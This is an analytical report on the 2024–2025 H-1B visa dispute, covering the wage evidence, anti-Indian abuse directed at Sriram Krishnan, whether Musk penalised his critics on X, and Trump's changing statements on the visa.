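The restrictionists were right that the H-1B mostly fills ordinary professional jobs. The most common job titles are "software engineer" and "software developer", and 85,000 new workers a year is too many for all of them to be exceptionally talented. They were also right that the big outsourcing firms pay H-1B workers well below what similar Americans earn. At Amazon and Meta, however, H-1B workers are expensive to employ.

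The claim that H-1B workers displace Americans is partly right. Some American graduates lose out to new H-1B colleagues, and people at client companies can lose their jobs to outsourcing. But the larger and more recent lottery study found no general loss of American jobs at firms that hire H-1B workers.

The tech allies were right that many companies grow when they get the foreign workers they ask for, and that multinationals move some jobs abroad when they can't get them. They also have good evidence that AI research in the United States depends on immigrants. Their weakest claim is that there is a permanent, general shortage of engineers, which Musk used to defend the visa at Christmas 2024. His later proposal to raise the minimum salary fits the evidence better, especially for outsourcing firms, provided the minimum accounts for a worker's experience.

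## How much of the backlash was hostility to Indians?

Hostility to Indians was a large part of the backlash from the first day, but nobody has measured how large. Researchers collected only abusive posts, so their figures cannot show how much of the criticism was abusive. The wording of the posts is more informative. Some people objected to a policy, some objected to Krishnan's birthplace, and some abused Indians in general. Loomer went from criticizing policy to abusing Indians within two days.

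### Did it matter that Krishnan was Indian?

Many critics wrote only about policy. The X user who compared a bigger H-1B programme to NAFTA had misunderstood Krishnan's proposal but did not mention his origins. In the remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), Shanahan blamed technology companies for wanting "cheap labor" and said nothing about Indians.

By contrast, the user who asked whether anyone had voted "for this Indian to run America" did not mention any policy. Another post, reproduced by New India Abroad, began, "No matter what Sriram Krishnan says, he is INDIA First," and claimed that "their only goal" was to import Indians to replace American workers. The post raised a concern about jobs, but it also dismissed in advance anything Krishnan might say, and the word "their" treated him as one of a group with a single purpose.

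Comparing Krishnan with Trump's other appointees helps to separate the effect of his views from that of his origins. Fortune (2025) points out that Musk and Sacks are also foreign-born, yet Krishnan's appointment was the one that drew "an overtly racist outcry". Sacks had a more senior job than Krishnan, and Trump had promised green cards for foreign graduates on Sacks's podcast. But Trump had also chosen Jay Bhattacharya, who was born in Kolkata, to run the National Institutes of Health. AsAmNews, an Asian American news site, calls the Krishnan row "the first clash between Indian Americans and MAGA", which suggests that Bhattacharya's appointment had caused much less trouble. The combination of Krishnan's Indian origins and his public support for more skilled immigration seems to have mattered more than either alone.

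Resentment may have been building, though. New Lines Magazine argues that the row exposed anxiety about how many Indian Americans Trump had appointed. It also reports that many of the earliest hostile posts came from accounts linked to white nationalists, who would have needed little provocation.

### What Loomer said about Indians

Loomer's first post, on 23 December, was about green cards and jobs for American students. By Christmas Eve she was calling Indians "third world invaders" and mocking their hygiene in the same post. The Independent reports that she also wrote, "The average IQ in India is 76." Followers of the white supremacist Nick Fuentes gave her a good deal of support.

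The claim about intelligence did not support her argument about jobs. Even a reliable average for a country of 1.4 billion people would be weak evidence about the engineers American companies hire from there, most of whom have a master's degree. The claim is also hard to reconcile with her warning that Indians would take jobs from American graduates. She could have answered that they get the jobs by accepting lower pay, but then their intelligence would be irrelevant.

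Loomer said she was "not racist against Indians" and that she objected to "slave laborers from India". When another user shared old videos of her praising Ramaswamy, she replied, "I don't hate Indians," and called him a great communicator, according to Soap Central's *What did Laura Loomer say?*. She told someone else, "It's not hate. It's the truth." Her praise for Ramaswamy shows that she could admire an individual Indian American who campaigned for Trump. It does not change the meaning of her posts about Indians as a people, and visa reform would not have addressed the objections in those posts.

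Loomer partly backed down in March 2026 at a conference in New Delhi. Mediaite's *Laura Loomer Gets Eviscerated At India Today Conclave* reports that the moderator asked about her old posts, most of which she had deleted. "I shouldn't have said some of the things that I said," she answered, and apologised if she had offended people. But she refused to apologise for her comments on the H-1B, saying her job was "to speak for Americans". Rajdeep Sardesai, an Indian television journalist, told her from the audience that she was "brazenly racist and Islamophobic". Soon afterwards she again blamed "cheap Indian labor" for making Americans jobless, according to New India Abroad's *IAAC defends H-1B workers after Loomer attack*.

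### Counting the posts

The best-known count comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank. Udupa and colleagues searched X for anti-Indian slurs and words such as "H1B", "Indians" and "immigration", and looked for accounts that promoted white supremacist or xenophobic ideas. They then followed reposts and follower networks to find more such accounts. From this material they chose the 128 anti-Indian posts, by 85 accounts, that best illustrated the main themes. These posts had 138.5 million views by 3 January 2025.

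The researchers classified 47 of the posts as general xenophobia, much of it about Indians replacing white workers. Another 35 portrayed Indians as dirty. Only 11 mentioned the H-1B or any other visa, although "H1B" was one of the search terms. The most viewed post, with 17.4 million views, was a video of a white man imitating Indian street food vendors. The next most viewed post that the study describes, with 12.3 million, was about supposedly incompetent Indian factory workers. Together these two posts drew more than a fifth of all the views. Neither seems to have had anything to do with Krishnan or American visas, so some people were evidently using the row to ridicule Indians over unrelated matters.

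Still, the researchers searched for hateful posts, so the study cannot show how common such posts were. They looked for slurs and followed white supremacist networks, a method unlikely to include people who criticised the H-1B politely. The study has no figures for an ordinary fortnight, so it cannot measure how much the abuse had grown. Views are also a poor measure of agreement, because they include people who were appalled. Khanna and Sacks probably brought many more such readers to the post about "this Indian" when they answered it.

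Monthly counts are better for showing change. Stop AAPI Hate, a coalition that campaigns against anti-Asian racism, uses data from Moonshot, which monitors extremist users and channels on 4chan, X and similar sites. Slurs against South Asians in these places rose from 36,136 in November 2024 to 63,258 in January 2025, according to The Hill's *Group finds anti-Asian hate surging following Trump election*. Stop AAPI Hate's *Asian Communities Face Surge in Hate* reports that Moonshot also found 884 threats of violence against South Asians in December, about three-quarters of all threats against Asians that month.

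Stop AAPI Hate (2025) links the December surge to the H-1B debate. The link is plausible, but the debate began on 22 December, and a monthly total does not show how many threats came after that. Slurs reached their record in January, when the argument had become quieter. The group also blames Trump's election victory and his language about immigrants, and these data cannot separate the causes. Regular users of extremist forums are also hardly typical of restrictionists, let alone of Trump's voters.

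Hostility to South Asians had been growing well before Trump chose Krishnan. Stop AAPI Hate's *South Asians Face Surge in Hate* (2024) describes a steady rise from January 2023 to August 2024. The group attributes a peak in that period to the growing political prominence of Kamala Harris and Usha Vance, JD Vance's wife, who are both of Indian descent.

### Were accusations of racism a way to avoid talking about wages?

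Restrictionists complained that the tech allies called them racists to avoid answering their argument about wages. Loomer asked why people were "so incapable of hearing the truth without screeching 'racism'". In January, Bannon was still complaining that Musk had called the movement racist.

The argument about wages was a serious one, especially when it concerned the big outsourcing firms, and Sanders and others with no hostility to Indians also made it. The Indian-born entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa told the German broadcaster DW that big technology companies would "rather have stable employees who can't easily leave and who earn lower salaries". A commentary in Fortune (2025) praised the achievements of Indian Americans but also said that the visa often felt like "modern indentured servitude". Malik (2025) thought both sides were partly right, "but usually for desperately wrong reasons".

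Restrictionists complained that their opponents used accusations of racism to avoid discussing wages. Musk came closest to doing this when he called his critics "contemptible fools" and later explained that he had meant racists, but within two days he was proposing a higher minimum salary himself. Sacks mostly answered Loomer by correcting her facts.

Concern about wages also explains very little of the abuse. That concern is a complaint about employers, which could be remedied by higher pay, fewer visas or more freedom to change jobs. Posts about cow dung or intelligence don't support any of these remedies. Krishnan was also a poor target for the complaint, because Indians who get green cards sooner can leave employers who underpay them. It was fair to call what Loomer wrote about Indians racist, but Shanahan's remarks about cheap labour would not have justified the same charge against her.

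### How Indian Americans responded

Indian Americans disagreed about the visa and about what to call the attacks. Sampath (2024), in *The Visa That Divided MAGA*, argued that the H-1B had become "a stand-in for racism". Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, called the attacks "Hinduphobic". Udupa and colleagues rejected the term because the posts also targeted Sikhs, and because it echoed the Hindu nationalist idea that to be Indian is to be Hindu. Loomer's defence in New Delhi fits their view, since she called herself "an advocate for Hindus" while apologising for what she had said about Indians.

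Newslaundry's *The H-1B visa debate* (2025) reports that some Trump supporters responded to Indians who complained of racism by pointing to caste discrimination among Indians. Caste discrimination is a real problem, but it has no bearing on whether the posts about Krishnan were racist.

The attacks were especially awkward for Indian Americans who had worked for Trump's victory. Utsav Sanduja, who ran Hindus for America First, said that after the election "we saw this groundswell of hate toward the Hindus and Indians". He blamed "toxic influencers" who, he said, were not even loyal to the Republican Party. His political action committee closed in early 2026, according to American Kahani's *Return of the Dotbusters?*. Raw Story's *MAGA infighting threatens Trump-backed candidate for governor* reports that the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza, who was born in Mumbai, also began criticizing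 anti-Indian racism in Trump's movement.

Loyalty to Trump did little to protect Indian Americans from hostility. When Kash Patel, his FBI director, posted a message for the Hindu festival of Diwali in October 2025, users told Patel, who was born in New York, to go back to India. When Harmeet Dhillon, the Sikh head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, condemned the harassment of Indian truck drivers, Trump supporters accused her of siding with "her co-ethnics". The New Republic's *Surprise! Vivek Ramaswamy’s Turning Point Event Derailed by Racism* describes a conservative student event in Montana that October where people questioned whether someone of Ramaswamy's religion and ethnicity was suited to politics.

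None of this clearly moved Indian Americans back to the Democrats. In a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace survey published in February 2026, 46% called themselves Democrats, down from 52% in 2020.

### The trend after January 2025

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how hostile ideas spread online, counted about 24,600 anti-Indian posts on X in 2025 that had at least ten likes each. Nearly 14,000 accounts wrote them, and they drew more than 300 million views. The Tribune's *Online anti-Indian hate surge* reports that the volume had nearly tripled since 2024.

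The American Bazaar, an Indian American news site, concluded from the institute's figures that a concentrated group of accounts was driving the hostility, rather than a grassroots movement. Three accounts attracted a fifth of all the reposts, but they wrote only about 2% of the posts and received little more than a tenth of the likes. A few accounts had unusual influence, but with 14,000 authors, many people must also have posted without being organised.

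The clearest spike followed Trump's decision on 19 September 2025 to impose the $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions, a policy that restrictionists had wanted. The institute found about 300 anti-Indian posts a day on 19 and 20 September, compared with the usual 50 to 100. Using separate data from Moonshot, Stop AAPI Hate found that on 20 September one anti-Indian slur reached its highest daily total since December 2024. Many of the popular posts in the institute's collection both applauded the payment and abused Indians.

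Other spikes had little or nothing to do with visas. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Indian Racism on X (July–September 2025)* (2025) analysed 680 widely seen racist posts from 1 July to 7 September, which had 281 million views. According to Scroll, the posts came from a collection of 5,124. August was the worst month, with a tariff dispute between the United States and India and a crash in Florida in which a Sikh truck driver made an illegal U-turn and three people died. Posts about the crash made up 74 of the 680 but received a third of the views. The increase from 128 posts in the first study to 680 in the second doesn't show that hostility grew fivefold, because the second study covered a longer period and used a larger collection.

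Moonshot's figures suggest that the number of threats against South Asians in December 2024 was exceptional but not unique. It found 884 that month, 879 in August 2025 and 674 in September 2025.

Researchers treat the row over Krishnan as an early peak in hostility and mostly attribute later peaks to later events. The American Bazaar's account of the institute's report starts with the hostility that followed his appointment, then links each rise in 2025 to news at the time. Stop AAPI Hate also points to the conflict between India and Pakistan and Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York. None of these studies tests whether 2025 would have been calmer if Trump had not appointed Krishnan. Ramaswamy's post about mediocrity is more directly connected to later abuse. When a Democrat running for governor of Ohio used it against him, some Trump supporters responded with open prejudice.

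The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from surveys and individual incidents. In the Carnegie survey, one in four Indian Americans said someone had called them a slur since the start of 2025, and 4% reported a physical assault. In February, speakers at council meetings in Frisco, a suburb of Dallas, complained of an "Indian takeover". The Texas Tribune reports that the councillors listening included Burt Thakur, a Navy veteran and Trump supporter born in New Delhi. In April, Trump reposted a podcast that attacked India and immigrants. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called the podcast "a racist rant" in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Condemns Trump for Amplifying Racist Rant Targeting India and Immigrants* (2026).

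## Did Musk punish his critics on X?

Musk probably approved of cutting off some critics' income from X, since he publicly agreed that they deserved it. The evidence that he took away their verification badges or hid their posts is weaker and rests mostly on timing.

The accusation was damaging because Musk owned the platform where the quarrel took place and called himself a "free speech absolutist". He had bought Twitter partly because he thought it treated conservatives unfairly. Loomer, whom Twitter had banned under its previous owners, once chained herself to the door of its headquarters. In February 2024 Musk wrote that he did not try to silence his critics "even on a platform that I own".

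### What happened on 26 and 27 December

Loomer spent much of Thursday 26 December attacking Musk, accusing him of serving China and of overstaying his welcome at Trump's Florida home. Musk replied, "Loomer is trolling for attention. Ignore." That night he posted "a reminder" that X shows a user's posts to fewer people if many "credible, verified subscriber accounts" mute or block that user. The first complaints about lost badges followed about an hour later, according to NBC Washington's *Elon Musk accused of censoring conservatives on X who disagree with him*. Axios' *MAGA vs. Musk* puts the gap at a few hours.

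Loomer said she had lost her badge, her Premium subscription and her paying subscribers. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *Elon Musk's Newest Critics on X Just Paid the Price*, she added that X had barred her from buying Premium again, although she was already paying for it. Early on Friday she said X had also locked her account for 12 hours.

Gavin Wax, president of the New York Young Republican Club, and Owen Shroyer, a host on the conspiracy channel Infowars, both lost their badges and said X had put them "under review". So did ConservativePAC, a pro-Trump group, which said all of its influencers had lost theirs too. NBC News counted at least 14 affected accounts, all of which could still post. ConservativePAC's chairman, Preston Parra, put the number at about 53, including Loomer's, according to *MAGA opponents of Elon Musk claim he stripped them of their X badges* (O'Sullivan,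 2024). X also suspended several less prominent accounts.

The Daily Beast's *'Loyal' Laura Loomer's Claims Censorship by 'Trump Official' Elon Musk* reports that Loomer had her badge back by the week of Trump's inauguration in January but still could not earn money from her account. It is unclear whether or when everyone else got their badges back.

### What a badge is worth

Twitter used to give blue badges to well-known accounts whose authenticity it had checked. Since 2023 they have come with a paid Premium subscription, and X states on its help page that a badge does not mean it has checked the owner's identity. (In December 2025 the European Commission ruled that the badge misled users, a decision X is contesting in court.)

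Users who lose a badge can lose readers and money. X moves subscribers' replies higher in conversations. A former Twitter executive, quoted in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal carried, said the algorithm put paying users' opinions "on the top of the news feed". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found explicit boosts for paid badges in the platform's 2023 code. Verification is still an input to the newer ranking model, but the code X has released does not show how much weight it carries.

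Premium also lets users apply for a share of X's advertising revenue and for monthly payments from their followers. Another X user, who said he often disagreed with Loomer, put her paying subscribers at more than 2,500. She later estimated that the dispute had cost her $50,000, a figure that only she and X could check.

### Could an automatic rule have removed the badges?

The best innocent explanation is that many of the accounts got their badges through ConservativePAC. X sells organisations a subscription that also gives badges to their affiliated accounts, for $1,000 a month plus $50 for each affiliate. If the subscription ends, all of the affiliates lose their badges immediately.

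Late on Thursday, the pro-Trump commentator Shawn Farash suggested that ConservativePAC had lost its status, triggering a review of its affiliates. "It wasn't 'retaliation'," he wrote, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Civil Warriors*, and he predicted that the badges would soon return. A Community Note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) gave a similar explanation but said the group, which also used the name ConservativeOG, had lost its subscription "for an unknown reason".

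This would explain why so many badges disappeared at once, and why some of the people affected did not seem to be enemies of Musk. Kylie Jane Kremer, who ran Women for America First, lost her badge but said nobody she knew in MAGA had turned on him. Ryan Fournier, the chair of Students for Trump, noticed that his ConservativeOG badge had gone and had "no clue why". Haley, Gaetz and Coulter had all criticised the tech allies, but none of the reports lists them among those who lost badges.

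But Farash's theory does not explain why ConservativePAC lost its subscription that night. X's rules let it remove an organisation's badge without notice and "at its sole discretion", so a deliberate decision against ConservativePAC could have automatically removed the badges of about 50 affiliated accounts. ConservativePAC believed Musk had removed its badge because it had spoken out against H-1B visas, but a billing problem or a breach of the rules would have had the same effect on its affiliates.

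The theory also leaves part of Loomer's case unexplained. As an affiliate she would have lost her badge with the others, but she said she had been paying for Premium and could no longer buy it. Some of Musk's allies said instead that she lost her badge because she had changed her profile picture. A help page that X published before the dispute confirms that changing a picture temporarily removes the badge. Loomer called this explanation "a lie by X to cover up" what it had done to her, and Wax said he had changed nothing. The rule also does not mention barring anyone from Premium.

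X had a better documented reason for locking Loomer's account. The Independent's *MAGA civil war ramps up* reports her saying that X had accused her of sharing private information in a post containing a Federal Election Commission document. She said the address in it was blurred. The document was probably one of the donor records she apologised for sharing. X could therefore have locked her account regardless of her views on visas, though the reason she gave for the lock does not explain her missing badge.

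### What Musk said about it

X did not respond to questions from several news organisations. Musk did not explain what had happened to any particular account, but on Thursday night he wrote that accounts making "coordinated attacks" on others through mass muting and blocking would count as spam. "Live by the spam, die by the spam," he added. X's rules deny badges to accounts that show signs of spam or manipulation, but Musk gave no evidence that Loomer, Wax or Shroyer had organised any blocking.

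Nawfal, who had been discussing engineers with Musk, paraphrased the message as "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes", and Musk answered, "Yes." Loomer wrote that Musk was "now admitting it's retaliation", according to Mediaite's *Laura Loomer Calls Out Elon Musk's 'Retaliation'*. Her claim goes too far, because the exchange was about spam and neither man named anyone, but Musk did seem content to let people think his critics had brought the trouble on themselves.

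A reply Musk posted about a week later is stronger evidence. When a supporter defended "people getting demonetized for their inexcusable behavior", Musk wrote, "Exactly. The first amendment is protection for 'free speech', not 'paid speech' ffs." Mediaite's *Elon Musk Defends Stripping Critics of Monetization Amid Free Speech U-Turn* treats the removals as his own decision. The reply does not quite establish that, but Musk accepted that X had cut off people's earnings for their behavior, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the removals were all accidental results of billing or profile pictures.

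Musk did not specify the behaviour, and he could have meant spam or racist abuse rather than disagreement with him. Many of the accounts had posted a lot of abuse. New Lines Magazine reports that accounts linked to white nationalists lost their badges or were suspended shortly after they criticised Musk. It argues that X seemed to be acting against hate speech for the first time, but only after the people posting it had turned on Musk. If so, X may have applied a legitimate rule for a self-interested reason.

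X's treatment of journalists also makes retaliation more plausible. In October 2023 it removed the badge of The New York Times, which made the newspaper's account, with 55 million followers, harder to tell from impostors (Owen, 2023, *Elon Musk's X has removed The New York Times' verification badge*). The same year Musk threatened to give National Public Radio's account name to someone else. A Washington Post analysis found that X was secretly slowing traffic to The New York Times, Facebook and other sites he disliked. In 2024 X suspended the journalist Ken Klippenstein after he published a document about JD Vance that Iranian hackers had allegedly stolen from Trump's campaign. Axios describes these actions as punishments ostensibly based on X's policies. Musk's other critics had therefore been making similar complaints for more than a year when conservatives lost their badges in December.

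X presumably has records of who ended ConservativePAC's subscription, who barred Loomer from Premium and what reason they gave. These records could show whether Musk ordered these actions, an employee took them without an order, or software did. Shroyer did not directly blame Musk, and later suggested that people Musk had delegated power to might be abusing it.

### Did X hide their posts?

The main evidence is an April 2025 New York Times analysis, which The Independent's *How Laura Loomer and other far-right users saw their X engagements plummet* summarises. The Times looked at the average daily views of three users who had attacked Musk's position on visas. Loomer's views fell from over 200,000 in late December to around 50,000 in early January, then rose to nearly 300,000 in February. Views for Anastasia Maria Loupis, another far-right activist, fell from over 200,000 to the low tens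 of thousands. Shroyer's fell from hundreds of thousands to about the same level.

These large falls do not prove that X singled anyone out. All three had been in a public fight with the platform's most followed user, which probably inflated their views in late December. Ruling out an ordinary decline would require comparing them with similar accounts that had joined the argument without criticising Musk, and The Independent does not report such a comparison. The lost badges do not seem to explain the falls, since The New York Times found no obvious connection between Loomer's reach and whether she had Premium.

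Loupis's case is the most suspicious. She opened a second account that reached more people than her first, despite having fewer followers. If the public had lost interest in her, both accounts should have suffered, so something was apparently holding back the original. Someone at X may have penalized it, but the cause may also have been the automatic effect Musk had described in his reminder, since people who had blocked or muted her old account would not necessarily have blocked the new one.

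Musk had some influence over that automatic effect without touching the software. He had told his roughly 219 million followers to ignore Loomer, and if enough of them muted or blocked her, the algorithm would reduce her reach. Her reach recovered when he began responding to her posts again. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar connection in data from after Musk bought Twitter but before he renamed it. Right-leaning accounts seemed to gain exposure because they posted agitating material and received attention from Musk, not necessarily because of their politics. The study found only correlations, but it suggests that Loomer could have lost and regained readers largely through Musk's attention.

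A general change to X's algorithm might also have contributed. Social Media Today reported that on 4 January Musk complained that X was promoting "too much negativity" and announced an adjustment in favour of informative and entertaining posts. He said the change was "coming soon", so it cannot explain a fall that began in December, but it might have prolonged it. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes without X's records of any limits on these three accounts.

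### Free speech and "paid speech"

Raheem Kassam, a co-founder of Bannon's *War Room*, summed up the restrictionists' disappointment with "Meet the new boss, same as the old boss". Loomer called Musk a "free speech fraud". She and others had believed he would protect their posts even when he disliked them.

Musk's reply about "paid speech" did not really answer this. The First Amendment restrains the government, and X is a private company, so the law did not oblige him to carry his critics' posts, paid or unpaid. They were holding him to his own promises. X says in its help centre that it will not "block, limit, or remove content" because of someone's opinions. Stopping Loomer's income would not literally break that promise, but hiding her posts for criticising Musk would.

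The distinction between speech and payment is somewhat persuasive for advertising revenue, which X chooses to share, but less so for subscriptions. Loomer pointed out that the subscription money was "not Elon's money", since her supporters had chosen to pay her.

Musk also ridiculed Nick Fuentes for "claiming censorship while simultaneously getting millions of views". That was a fair reply to Fuentes, but it would not have been a fair reply to Loomer, who had lost about three-quarters of her daily views. Musk had earlier defended "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", which would allow X to leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone. But in November 2024 he had written that "there is no shadowbanning anymore", meaning X no longer hid users' posts without telling them.

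After the inauguration Loomer changed her argument and accused "a Trump administration official" of censoring her. This accusation was potentially more serious, because the First Amendment limits what officials can do to their critics. It could not easily apply to the badges lost in December, when Trump was not yet president and Musk held no government post. From late January, it was less clear whether it could apply to X's actions. *Elon Musk uses his X ownership to be a mouthpiece for Trump* (2025), from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, quotes Steven Livingston, a scholar of politics and technology, asking, "Where does X and Elon Musk end and the government begin?" To win such a case, Loomer would have had to show that X was still penalising her for her opinions and that Musk was using government power when it did so.

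## Where did Trump stand?

Trump contradicted himself about the H-1B visa programme. In 2016 he said the country should end it, and in December 2024 he said he had always liked it. His first-term policies were more consistent than his words. He told his cabinet to steer the visas towards better-paid workers and suspended most new arrivals during the pandemic, but he did not abolish the programme.

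### The 2016 campaign

When Trump first ran for president, his campaign website warned that more visas for skilled workers would "decimate American workers". But according to NDTV, he said at a CNBC debate in October 2015 that it was "fine" for people to come if the country needed them and they came legally.

The moderator Megyn Kelly asked Trump about the contradiction at a debate in Detroit on 3 March 2016. He answered, "I'm changing. I'm changing." According to the transcript from The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, he said Silicon Valley "absolutely" had to have highly skilled people. He also complained that foreigners who graduated from Harvard or Stanford got "shoved out" when they wanted to stay.

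Trump took this back almost at once. In *Statement by Donald J. Trump on Position on Visas* (2016), dated the same day as the debate, he called the H-1B "neither high-skilled nor immigration" because companies used it to replace Americans with cheaper temporary workers. He promised to "end forever the use of the H-1B as a cheap labor program" and to make employers hire Americans first, with "No exceptions". Stoltzfoos (2016), in *Oops! Trump Reverses Himself Again About H-1B Guest Workers*, pointed out that Trump had just won the endorsement of Jeff Sessions, an Alabama senator who led the campaign against such visas.

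A week later Trump went further. In The American Presidency Project's *Republican Candidates Debate in Miami, Florida* (2016), he called the H-1B "very, very bad for workers" and "unfair", and said "we should end it." He also wanted to stop issuing green cards to foreign workers for at least a year. He admitted that his own companies used the H-1B and said they "shouldn't be allowed to", but argued that a businessman takes advantage of whatever the law permits.

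### What he did in his first term

The "Buy American and Hire American" order, which Trump signed on 18 April 2017, was much milder than these promises. The text in the White House archive tells four cabinet members to suggest reforms so that H-1B visas go to the "most-skilled or highest-paid" applicants. It did not cut the number of visas or require employers to hire Americans first. Musk's December 2024 proposal to raise the minimum salary had much the same aim.

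The order itself changed no visa rules, but officials became stricter. A National Foundation for American Policy study found that the government demanded more evidence from employers and refused more petitions (cited in Gomez Licon, 2024, *Donald Trump's Truth Social business applied for the foreign worker visa*). President Joe Biden revoked the order five days after taking office in January 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

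Trump took his harshest measure on 22 June 2020, when unemployment was above 13%, by barring most new H-1B workers from entering the country until the end of the year. The proclamation also covered the L visa, which Krishnan had used in 2007, and the H-2B, which Trump's clubs used for seasonal staff. It exempted people who were already in the country or had visas, and officials could admit others in the national interest, for example to treat Covid-19 patients.

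To justify the ban, Trump cited the number of Americans out of work, including more than 20 million who had lost jobs in industries that were asking for H-1B and L workers. But he also wrote that in ordinary times "properly administered temporary worker programs can provide benefits to the economy". That is much closer to the 2017 order than to what he had said in Miami.

### Green cards with diplomas

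On the All-In podcast in June 2024, Trump proposed automatic green cards for foreign graduates of US colleges. ABC News' *Trump proposes green cards for foreign grads of US colleges* reports that he included two-year junior colleges and vowed to address the matter on his first day in office. When the hosts asked him to promise companies more ability to "import the best and brightest", he replied, "I do promise," according to Fortune (2025).

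He blamed the pandemic for his failure to do this as president. That is a weak excuse, since he had been in office for three years when it began, and his 2017 order did not mention graduates. But the idea was not new to him. In Detroit in 2016, he had made almost the same complaint about losing talented graduates, a week before he called for a pause on green cards.

His campaign narrowed the offer the day after the podcast came out. In *Trump proposes giving green cards to all noncitizen college graduates*, Ibssa and Kim (2024) quote Karoline Leavitt, the campaign's press secretary, as saying there would be an "aggressive vetting process". She said only "the most skilled graduates" would qualify, and they must never undercut American wages. In *Trump green card comments angered some Republicans but could appeal to business*, Barone (2024) writes that this clarification followed outrage from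 Republicans opposed to immigration.

Leavitt's version could have meant a few thousand people a year, while Trump's might have meant hundreds of thousands. Trump did little to settle which was right. Price (2024) reports in *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* that he did not make the idea a regular part of his campaign or explain how he would carry it out.

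### "I've always liked the visas"

Trump first commented on the H-1B row on 28 December 2024, when he told the New York Post, "I've always liked the visas." *Trump backs immigration visas for skilled workers* (Ma, 2024) quotes him calling the H-1B "a great program" and saying, "I have many H-1B visas on my properties." Musk's supporters celebrated the remarks.

Trump's claim in an interview that he had "always" supported H-1B visas was plainly untrue. In *Trump backs Musk and Ramaswamy on H-1B visas* (2024), the Washington Examiner treated the interview as a change of stance and expected it to lead to better conditions for applicants. Fuentes quoted Trump's 2016 remarks and accused him of "selling out" to Silicon Valley donors.

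Trump did not commit to any policy in the interview. ABC News' *Trump appears to side with Musk, tech allies in debate* noted that he did not seem to have addressed whether he would change the number of visas or how companies used them. His transition team had been no clearer when The New York Times asked about his position on work visas. It sent a 2020 speech in which he praised American citizens for building the country.

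### Which visas did his businesses use?

Trump's companies have hired many foreign workers, but mostly on other visas, which don't require a degree. The H-2B is for temporary jobs outside farming, such as waiting tables at a resort in high season, and the H-2A is for farm work.

*Trump weighs in on immigrant visa debate but offers little clarity* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that the government had approved more than 1,000 H-2 workers for Trump's companies over 20 years. In *Trump vows to 'hire American.' His businesses keep hiring foreign guest workers*, Devine counted more than 2,100 approved positions for foreign workers since 2008, most of them H-2B. The 2024 total was 209, including cooks, housekeepers, servers and desk clerks. The Independent reports that Forbes, which evidently counted differently, called the 184 workers the Trump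 Organization sought in 2025 a record.

The H-1B numbers are far smaller. The New York Times found that Trump's companies had filed a dozen applications since 2019, mostly for quality control managers, and had withdrawn most of them. Gomez Licon describes a review of petitions since 2009 showing that Trump had used the H-1B mainly for foreign fashion models, who can qualify without a degree, and for a few hotel and resort workers.

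Trump's social media company also applied for an H-1B visa in June 2022, for a job paying $65,000, in the lowest wage category. The government approved the application. The company says that it never hired the worker and that earlier managers had applied, although its current chief executive, Devin Nunes, was already in charge. The Labor Department had no record that the company had asked to withdraw the application.

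Trump had used the H-1B, as he admitted in 2016, but the records suggest that his "many" visas were mostly H-2Bs. His own examples support this. On 21 January 2025 he said he had hired maître d's, wine experts and "high-quality waiters" through the H-1B programme, but a waiter's job does not normally qualify for that visa. Although he had said in Miami that nobody knew the two visas better, he may have confused them.

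Bannon told The New York Times that he opposed the H-2 visas as well, so the mistake would not have reassured him. The argument about H-2 visas is much like the one about H-1B visas. In Detroit, Trump said he hired foreigners at Mar-a-Lago because Americans did not want jobs that lasted only from November to March. Some of his former staff told Devine that more Americans would apply if the clubs paid better. Marco Rubio, then a rival candidate, accused Trump of using H-2B workers because they were "basically" captive and he did not have to compete for them on wages. Trump replied that other hotels did the same and that it was legal. Eight years later, Coulter made almost the same complaint about H-1B workers.

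### "Both sides of the argument"

On New Year's Eve a reporter at Mar-a-Lago asked Trump why he had changed his mind. "I didn't change my mind," he said, and added that the country needed "smart people" and "a lot of people coming in". The reporter objected, "But sir, you changed your position!", according to Mediaite's *'You Changed Your Position!' Reporter Confronts Trump Outside New Year's Party*. Check Your Fact agreed in *Did President Trump 'Never' Change His Mind About H1-B Visas?* (2025) that Trump appeared to have softened his position.

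Trump gave his fullest answer on his first full day back in office, when a journalist asked whether he wanted to keep the H-1B visa or get rid of it. "I like both sides of the argument," he said, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, but he argued only for the visa. He said competent foreigners help businesses expand and may train people who lack their qualifications, and that "we do that through" the H-1B. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank were beside him, and he mentioned that both needed engineers.

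### The Ingraham interview

Trump defended the H-1B in a Fox News interview that aired on 11 November 2025, less than two months after he imposed the $100,000 payment in September. Laura Ingraham asked whether his administration would cut H-1B numbers because they held down American wages. "I agree — but you also do have to bring in talent," he said, according to Judd's *Trump says United States doesn't have people with 'certain talents'*. When Ingraham said the country had plenty of talented people, he answered, "No, you don't."

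Trump said employers could not take people who had been out of work for years and have them make missiles. His other example was a Hyundai plant in Georgia, where immigration agents had detained 475 workers that September, most of them South Koreans. He said some of them had come to teach Americans how to make batteries, which is dangerous work, and told Ingraham, "You're going to need that." Rogelberg (2025), in *Trump, who slapped an extra $100,000 on the H-1B visa*, took this as a hint that Trump thought the raid was a mistake.

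Neither example has much to do with the typical H-1B worker, who writes software. A restrictionist could let in Korean battery specialists for a year and still oppose 85,000 new H-1B workers annually. Trump's point about training also supports temporary visas better than green cards, since the specialists can go home once the training is done.

Many of Trump's supporters heard only that he thought Americans lacked talent, which was close to what Ramaswamy had said the previous Christmas. RedState (2025), a pro-Trump site, reported that some of his bigger supporters were concerned. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Defends H-1B Visas as Needed Despite Moves to Raise Costs* (2025) contrasted his words with his administration's actions. Trump did not seem worried about the MAGA movement's opinion. The Independent reports that after a backlash over visas for Chinese students, he claimed to know better than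 anybody what MAGA wanted.

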